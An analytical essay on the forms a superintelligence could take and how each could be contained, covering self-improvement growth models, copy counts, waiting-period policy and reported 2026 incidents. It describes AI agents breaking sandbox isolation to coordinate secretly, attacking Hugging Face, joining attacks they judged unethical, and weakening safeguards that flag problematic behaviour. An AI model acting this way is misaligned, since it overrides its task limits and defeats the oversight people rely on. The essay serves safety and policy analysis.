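# The forms a superintelligence could take and how each could be contained

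## What superintelligence is, the forms it could take, and what containing it means

A superintelligence is an AI system, single or collective, that outperforms large organisations of human experts on virtually all tasks. No publicly known system does so yet. It could be one program that keeps improving itself, a million copies of one program, several different AIs that cooperate because each benefits, or a loose network of specialised programs that no one designed as a whole. These forms differ in where the hardware is, who runs it and how many people would have to act to switch it off, so they also differ in how hard they would be to contain. Containing a system means limiting what it can reach or affect, whatever its goals.

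The usual reference point below superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, without specifying which humans. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work "far beyond human level", and warn that other authors define it differently.

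*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a more concrete bar. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median human. A superintelligence would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It would also need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited access to newer tools they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no system would ever count as better than they are. A system must also excel in more than one domain, which rules out DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, AlphaFold. A system that matched human experts at everything but surpassed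 them at nothing would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

This bar draws on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues use the score loosely, in support of their view that intelligence is a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are regions some way apart, and that the exact borders matter little.

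They also allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of running programs, and they set the bar so high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. That simplification is sensible for measuring capability, but it hides most of the containment problem. A million programs in one company's data centre might be as capable as a million spread over a thousand companies, but stopping the first group would be a very different job from stopping the second.

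### Models, copies and agents

Today's AI systems are software. A model is a trained AI program, defined by its weights, the numbers that training produces. During training, a computer runs the program on very large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Engineers measure this work by counting individual arithmetic operations, called FLOP. Running a model, also called inference, means giving it an input and computing its output.

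A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the file secret, while others publish it, which lets anyone download the model, alter it and use it without oversight. Casper and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the skill.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own inputs and memory. An agent is an instance that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It may write and run code, act on websites or pass part of the task to other agents.

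Software of this kind can do several things that a brain cannot. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI can move to another computer, perhaps even while running, and that its operator can pause it for any length of time and then resume it. A copy can include the memory as well as the weights, so it starts with everything the original had learned. Instances of the same model can also directly share the changes that learning makes to their weights. Operators can routinely pause a program, a form of control that no government has over a rival organisation, but stopping one instance does not stop copies elsewhere.

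As of late 2026, AI is superhuman in many respects, though Genewein and colleagues judge that it is not yet general enough to count as AGI. In one of their examples, AI proved that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. AI has also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Such systems increasingly work in large teams, some of which nobody intended. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep each one isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned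 message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Faster, more numerous or better

The best-known division of superintelligence into kinds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. In his passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To it, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

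A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips "that of any current cognitive system", according to a definition quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Companies and governments are weak versions of this, and a company with a million tireless AI employees might be a strong one. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between humans and other animals, since a chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not prove a theorem.

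These kinds suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online group reading the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side may be only a little quicker than one. A collective needs work that can be split into parallel parts, and communication among its members adds overhead. It has an advantage when its members bring different knowledge and approaches. Bostrom held that these differences would matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any kind could develop the others.

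The post also objects that speed, numbers and quality are ways in which intelligence can be better, and that two systems that are better in the same way may have nothing else in common. A speed superintelligence could sit in one building or run on rented machines in forty countries, and anyone planning to contain it would want to know which before knowing how fast it thinks.

The number of independent powers in the world is a separate question. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one else could thwart. It may contain many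 agents with separate aims, so in principle even a network of AIs could form one. A powerful self-improving system with equally powerful rivals would not be a singleton.

The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powers remain and none can overrule the rest. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely in the long run and saw advantages in it, such as an end to arms races. The danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When there are many states, a badly run one loses people to emigration or falls behind its neighbours, but a singleton would face neither pressure. Similarly, if several AI systems have similar strength, the others may be able to hold back one that goes wrong, which gives people a chance to learn from the failure. This works only if attacking is not much easier than defending. Otherwise, the other systems may be unable to stop even a single bad one.

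### Five forms

To be useful for containment, a classification has to start with how a system is put together and who runs it. Five forms cover most of the possibilities.

A superintelligence could be a single system that improves itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. It could also be a large population of instances of one model. A third form is a coalition of distinct AIs, possibly with different goals, that act together because each gains by it. A fourth is an agent network, in which many agents with different skills and owners trade or delegate tasks, with or without a central coordinator. If such a network had general intelligence but none of its members did, it would be a patchwork AGI. Finally, copies of a model may run with no responsible operator in charge, for instance because thieves took the weights or an agent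 copied itself to other machines. "Operator" here means the company or person who runs a system and can normally stop it.

The entries below describe a typical case of each form.

| Form | Number of units | Shared weights? | Who sets the goals | Where the hardware is | Operators who must act to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | One, perhaps with many instances | Yes, until the next version | The developer at first, later partly the system | One developer's data centres, owned or rented | One |
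| Many copies of one model | Thousands to millions | Yes | The developer in training, users in their instructions | A few large data centres; anywhere if the weights are public | One if the weights are secret; every holder if they are not |
| Coalition of distinct AIs | Two or more | No, or only in part | A different developer for each; the joint aim comes from bargaining | Several companies, perhaps several countries | Enough of the members' operators to break it up |
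| Agent network | Thousands or more | Some do, many do not | Many owners; nobody for the whole | Many companies, clouds and private machines | Many, with no fixed list |
| Copies outside any operator's control | Unknown | Usually | Nobody, or whoever took the weights | Rented, stolen or hijacked machines | No operator in charge; every host must find and remove its copies |

The last column varies the most, from one operator to an unknown number. It can't be inferred from the first column, so the number of AIs is a poor guide to how hard a system is to stop. A million copies in one company's data centres have one operator, while three AIs in a coalition may have three operators in countries that do not cooperate.

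Real systems can combine these forms and change from one to another. A self-improving system would probably use thousands of instances of itself as researchers, and might also buy services from an agent network. Genewein and colleagues stress that their four pathways from AGI to superintelligence (scaling, new algorithms, group formation and self-improvement) may all advance at the same time.

In the July 2026 incident, the form of the system changed so fast that a table describing it on the morning of 8 July would have been wrong in several columns by the evening of 11 July. OpenAI had launched separate instances of a few models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, all under one operator. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] became a key coordinator,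 and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. By then the instances were behaving as a coalition with a rough management structure. Three days after the first message, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, so part of their activity had moved to another company's hardware.

### Containment, control and alignment

People who write about AI safety often don't distinguish clearly between containment, control and alignment. Containment limits what a system can reach or affect. Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system. Alignment means that the system has goals its overseers, or humanity, would endorse.

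An AI aboard a space probe whose radio has failed would be contained, because it could affect nothing beyond the probe. Nobody would have control of it, because nobody could redirect it or switch it off. If it had acquired a goal its makers reject, such as photographing the wrong planet, it would also be misaligned. If the radio came back, the engineers would regain control, but the AI would still have the wrong goal.

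Authors define containment, control and alignment differently. Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft's AI division in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, uses "contain" to mean "secure and control", which combines containment with control. He describes aligning a system as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Much of the literature takes losing control to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI, and often leaves "control" undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people ultimately need to keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They could lose that through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. This matters most for agent networks, where a failure in how thousands of trading programs interact could interrupt deliveries even if every owner could still switch off their own agent.

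The most familiar tool of containment is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but found one another through a shared internal store of software packages. This was a failure of alignment as well as containment, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined an attack that they recognised as unethical and outside their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and reported researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent a repeat.

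Developers cannot install either kind of safeguard once and leave it. A barrier that holds one version of a system may not hold a more capable one, and goals that testers have checked in one version may change in the next. Suleyman concludes that people would have to contain and align a continuously self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity".

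## A single system that improves itself

The idea of a machine that improves itself past human ability dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

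Good left open whether one machine would surpass all other machines as well as all people. If it did, the machine or its owner might gain what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. A single project could then become a singleton.

### One project or many

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. Human researchers have always had to work with the brains they were born with, but an AI that improved its own design would also get better at finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When each splitting atom caused, on average,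 fewer than one other atom to split, the reaction died away. Once the team had pulled the control rods out far enough to raise that average above one, the reaction grew by itself.

Hanson agreed that AI could make the economy grow much faster. By his estimates, world output doubled about every thousand years in the farming era and every 15 years under industry, and the next era might cut that to weeks. But farming and industry spread because people traded and copied, and no single village or firm stayed far ahead for long. Hanson thought intelligence depends mostly on a huge stock of separately useful knowledge, so a project that shared and bought knowledge would beat one that tried to make it all alone.

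One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, partly as tools for building better tools. The rest of the industry copied these inventions, and Engelbart's team never took over the computer business. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had not changed the researchers' brains, which did most of the thinking.

So far the evidence on how progress happens favours Hanson. Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains in AI software largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Open-weight models have also stayed within about a year of the best closed ones. But companies try to keep what they learn secret. When the research organisation METR examined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's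 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### The loop step by step

At an AI company, the loop works roughly like this. Researchers think of a change to how a model learns, and AI agents now do many of the tasks that follow. The team writes the code, tests the change in small training runs and, if it works, includes it in a large one. The new model gets more useful work out of each chip, so the company can run it as a larger or more capable team of AI researchers on the chips it already has. That team then looks for the next change.

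A simple growth model describes how fast it turns. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of hardware can do. Let R be the total research effort so far. Then:

S = R^r

dR/dt = S

The first equation means that each doubling of total research effort doubles software efficiency r times. The second means that effort accumulates at rate S, because AI is now doing the research.

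To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI researchers get twice as much done per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1-r)/r) times as long as the last.

Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

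| r | Research per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 87 months | 321 months |

Research gets harder in every row. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more work than the last, but progress still speeds up because the workforce has become twice as productive. Below r = 1, the work required grows faster than the workforce's productivity, so progress slows.

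Taken literally, the case with r = 1.2 reaches infinite efficiency after 55 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, discussed it in the context of self-improvement in 1985. Genewein and colleagues note that in natural finite systems, frictions typically slow growth long before that point and bend the curve into an S shape. Nobody knows when this slowdown will come in AI research.

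The same equations bear on the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If two projects follow the same curve six months apart and learn nothing from each other, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts. By the leader's tenth doubling, its advantage has grown to about sixfold if r = 1.2, is still twofold if r = 1, and has shrunk to about 4% if r = 0.7. A lead grows only when r is above 1, and leaks to competitors would reduce it even then.

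### What r might be

Six months is a realistic starting doubling time. Genewein and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They also cite a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates about sixfold a year for modern models. These rates correspond to a doubling every 7.6 months and every 4.6 months. The rates alone don't determine r, because AI companies were also adding researchers and hardware at the same time. Estimating r requires working out how much of that extra effort went into each doubling.

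In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. In the simple growth model, ten doublings would take about 15 months at the top of that range and about 9,000 years at the bottom. The estimate makes an explosion plausible, but the range is too wide to show whether one would happen.

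A low r would not necessarily mean slow progress, because the amount of hardware is also growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, combines two yearly trends: models become ten times more efficient to run, and the hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold. On those trends, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. Once the two were equal, AI would dominate the total within months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

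### What could slow the loop

AI research also depends on slow, expensive experiments. The growth model has thinking as its only input, but testing a new training method requires a training run. If waiting for training runs takes up a fifth of the time between an idea and a result, even infinitely fast thinkers could make the process at most five times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) covers a later OpenAI survey, in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, but only 30% of its computing power, to keep its coding agents.

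More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, which partly offsets the limits on available computing. It helps less with the largest runs, and a change that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Tom's Hardware reports a scenario from Anthropic in which models can fully improve themselves and the pace depends almost entirely on available computing. In that scenario, human engineers spend their time on oversight and verification.

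The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that good ideas become harder to find. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This alone does not stop an explosion, as the case with r = 1.2 illustrates. Thorstad's stronger point is that a thousandfold gain in efficiency does not make a system a thousand times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI capabilities might follow the same pattern, grow exponentially, or fall anywhere in between.

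People also have to check the system's work, which gets harder as the work surpasses their own abilities. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is relatively easy to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. No program can verify in this way that a new training method leaves a model honest. A company that insists on human checks can move only as fast as its checkers. It could go faster by skipping the checks, but it would then know less about what it was building.

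### How much of AI research AI already does

The industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more powerful successors with little human guidance. In September OpenAI said that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, though before June they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Humans still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

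OpenAI updated its figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may not explain all of the rise.

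The people who work with these agents also complain about their judgement. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest models, but said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as code to the development of new models.

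Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how they allocate computing power. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

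The best outside evidence on whether all this activity speeds up progress comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. However, the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also comes from observation rather than a controlled experiment, and it covers well-defined tasks, which are the ones AI does best.

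Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the companies' data much more sceptically. Forecasters often track the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the length of task agents can complete 33-fold inside OpenAI and 41-fold inside Google. This is good evidence against forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary research. It doesn't refute METR's finding, since agents that can handle only short tasks may still speed up the people who use them.

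Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### One perimeter and little time

This form has a single operator, so it is the easiest of the five to draw a boundary around, and the company can switch the system off without anyone else's consent. OpenAI did something close to this in July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and later brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, of its latest models intended for deployment.

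But a perimeter offers less protection when the system inside it helps to maintain it. An AI that does AI research needs access to training code and computing clusters, and its tasks may include work on the monitoring software. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

Time is the larger problem, because testers have to check each new system the loop produces, and careful checks are slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, whereas the tenth doubling in the example with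 r = 1.2 takes only two months.

Engineers usually make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. That would not work if a self-improving system escaped with a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody would be strong enough to stop it and try again. Rivals might hold back a system with a 4% lead, as in Bostrom's multipolar world, but probably not one with a sixfold lead. Competition also gives every company a reason to shorten its safety checks. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely with aligned systems.

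### The proposed waiting period

One way to gain time is to slow the self-improvement loop. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability so that work on risks could keep up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

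In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compared the rule to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

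Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The two analyses share their main assumptions, so their broad agreement adds little confidence.

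The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when the company restricted work on Astra because of its hacking ability. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A waiting period would slow the loop more if the rules also limited what a company could do with the older model.

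Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Over six more generations of Claude, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

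Even so, a wait could allow time for testing. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which falls within the proposed 60 to 90 days, so outside evaluators could finish a similar study before a new model began work on its successor. They would need access from the first day, and the company would have to act on their findings.

The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested a different rule, under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing, though he does not favour slowing self-improvement. A competitor might still use the top model to build a better one, and the ban would then pass to that competitor. Progress would continue, but no company could keep using its own lead to extend that lead, which is how a single project would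 gain a decisive strategic advantage.

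## Many copies of one model

Training a model occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and afterwards the developer can use the same chips to run a great many instances of it. These instances could serve as the AI researchers in the self-improvement loop. The instances could also amount to a superintelligence without further improvement, because a large enough population might outperform any human organisation even if no single instance were better than a good human expert.

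### How many copies the training hardware can run

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Let N be the number of parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, and let D be the number of tokens the model processes in training. To process one token, a computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. In training it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4N. So:

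Training the model ≈ 6ND FLOP

Generating one token ≈ 2N FLOP

If training takes T seconds, the hardware performs 6ND/T FLOP a second. An instance that generates s tokens a second needs 2Ns FLOP a second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of instances:

(6ND/T) / (2Ns) = 3D/(T × s)

The number of copies a developer can run on its training hardware does not depend on the model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computing power to run, but its developer also needed ten times as much hardware to train it in the same time.

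Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 × 10^13 tokens in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, and each instance generates 50 tokens a second. The training hardware can then run about 150,000 instances at once, assuming the chips work as efficiently as they did in training. They are usually less efficient when running a model, because it generates tokens one after another and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If running the model is a quarter as efficient as training it, the number falls to about 40,000.

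| Training tokens | Training time | Tokens a second per instance | Instances at equal efficiency | Instances at a quarter of the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | 90 days | 50 | 154,000 | 39,000 |
| 4 × 10^13 | 90 days | 50 | 309,000 | 77,000 |
| 2 × 10^13 | 30 days | 50 | 463,000 | 116,000 |
| 2 × 10^13 | 90 days | 10 | 772,000 | 193,000 |

The 30-day case gives more instances because finishing sooner takes three times as many chips. The formula is a rough guide because it leaves out the extra computing for reinforcement learning, which would mean more hardware and so more instances, and the extra computing needed to work with very long documents, which would mean fewer.

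Each instance in the example would also think quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed. By that measure, a person thinks at 10 words a second, and an instance that generates 50 tokens a second thinks about four times as fast. The forecast projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 500 words a second.

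*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares the tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the tokens a human worker processes when reading, thinking and writing. It puts the number of digital workers at 7 million, although the figure in its abstract is tens of millions. Either way, these workers could do only a narrow set of tasks.

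The number of copies also grows quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and more efficient software together multiply the useful computing power available for AI about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, ten billion instances could run for every one that runs today, provided each needed no more computing power than today's.

### A country of geniuses

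In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described such a population as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of instances of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on separate tasks or together on one. A million instances at ten times human speed would need about 17 times as much hardware as the 150,000-instance example, even at equal efficiency.

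Instances of one model start with the same weights, so they have the same initial knowledge, skills and habits. Their operator can also give them a shared memory, such as a folder of notes that every instance can read and add to. What one instance learns can reach the others within seconds through the notes, or more slowly through training on records of its work. Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent may not learn to make good decisions from records of another agent's actions alone, because the records don't always show what caused what.

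A developer could also train one instance as a specialist, start thousands of copies when there was work for them, and halt them afterwards, whereas each new human specialist has to be trained from the beginning.

Instances of one model still have separate contexts, tasks and budgets. The context is the text an instance is working from, including its instructions and the results of its work so far. An instance checking invoices has no access to what another is doing on the same chip unless someone passes the information on. Each instance's budget limits its time, computing power or money. Two instances could even represent the buyer and the seller in the same negotiation.

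### The search with 950 agents

Anthropic has run a much smaller population of agents. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company announced that Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, as many as one person works in ten years.

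Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents first collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One system combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, which resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method. Human scientists then tested the system in the laboratory, but nobody yet knows what it does. The search suited many copies of one model because the agents could examine different enzymes without waiting for one another, but many other tasks are harder to divide.

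How much people guided the agents is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work contained essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the research. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggests. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

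Outside scientists also disagree. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and pointed out that the six authors include four senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents had taken a broad direction and then judged for themselves what mattered. The authors' seniority doesn't show how closely they directed the agents, since the laboratory tests needed biologists anyway. The initial prompt matters more. An instruction to look for unusual DNA next to these enzymes would have supplied part of the idea, whereas a request to find something interesting would have left nearly all of it to Claude.

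The answer also matters for containment, because a population without experts to choose its problems would achieve little unless it could find its own.

### When many copies are one agent

Shared weights alone don't make copies of a model a single agent. Millions of instances of a chatbot may be running at any moment, each helping a different person, and some of those people are working against each other. It makes more sense to call the instances one agent when they pursue a common aim and pass on what they learn, so that any of them could take over another's work. The 950 agents came much closer to this, since they had one assignment and their results went into one set of reports.

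Separate copies can also become a team without any change to their weights. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident started as separate test-takers and began working together once they could exchange messages. Anyone who wants to keep instances separate therefore has to watch the connections between them as well as the model.

Even without exchanging messages, copies of one model are less independent than different people would be. Given the same facts, they will often make the same choice, and each can predict the others well by considering what it would do itself.

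### A flaw in one copy is a flaw in all

Suppose a model reviews computer code and misses 10% of dangerous errors. If three reviewers missed errors independently, all three would miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. But if half of the misses come from a blind spot in the weights they share, 5% of the errors get past every copy, however many there are. A different model helps only to the extent that it has different blind spots.

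Running many copies of a model also makes rare failures common. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. But 150,000 copies that each did 100 tasks a day would do it about 15 times a day.

The copies might also all fail at once if the same document or event triggered the failure in each of them. Conventional software has failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

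Sameness also helps testers, because what they learn from one copy applies to all the others in similar situations, which is not true of human employees. If one copy fails, its operator can search the records of the others for the same failure and correct it in every copy.

### Do copies recognise and favour one another?

Companies increasingly use AI to check the work of other AI. Copies of one model share blind spots, which makes them less useful for checking each other, and they would be even less useful if they also went easy on their own copies.

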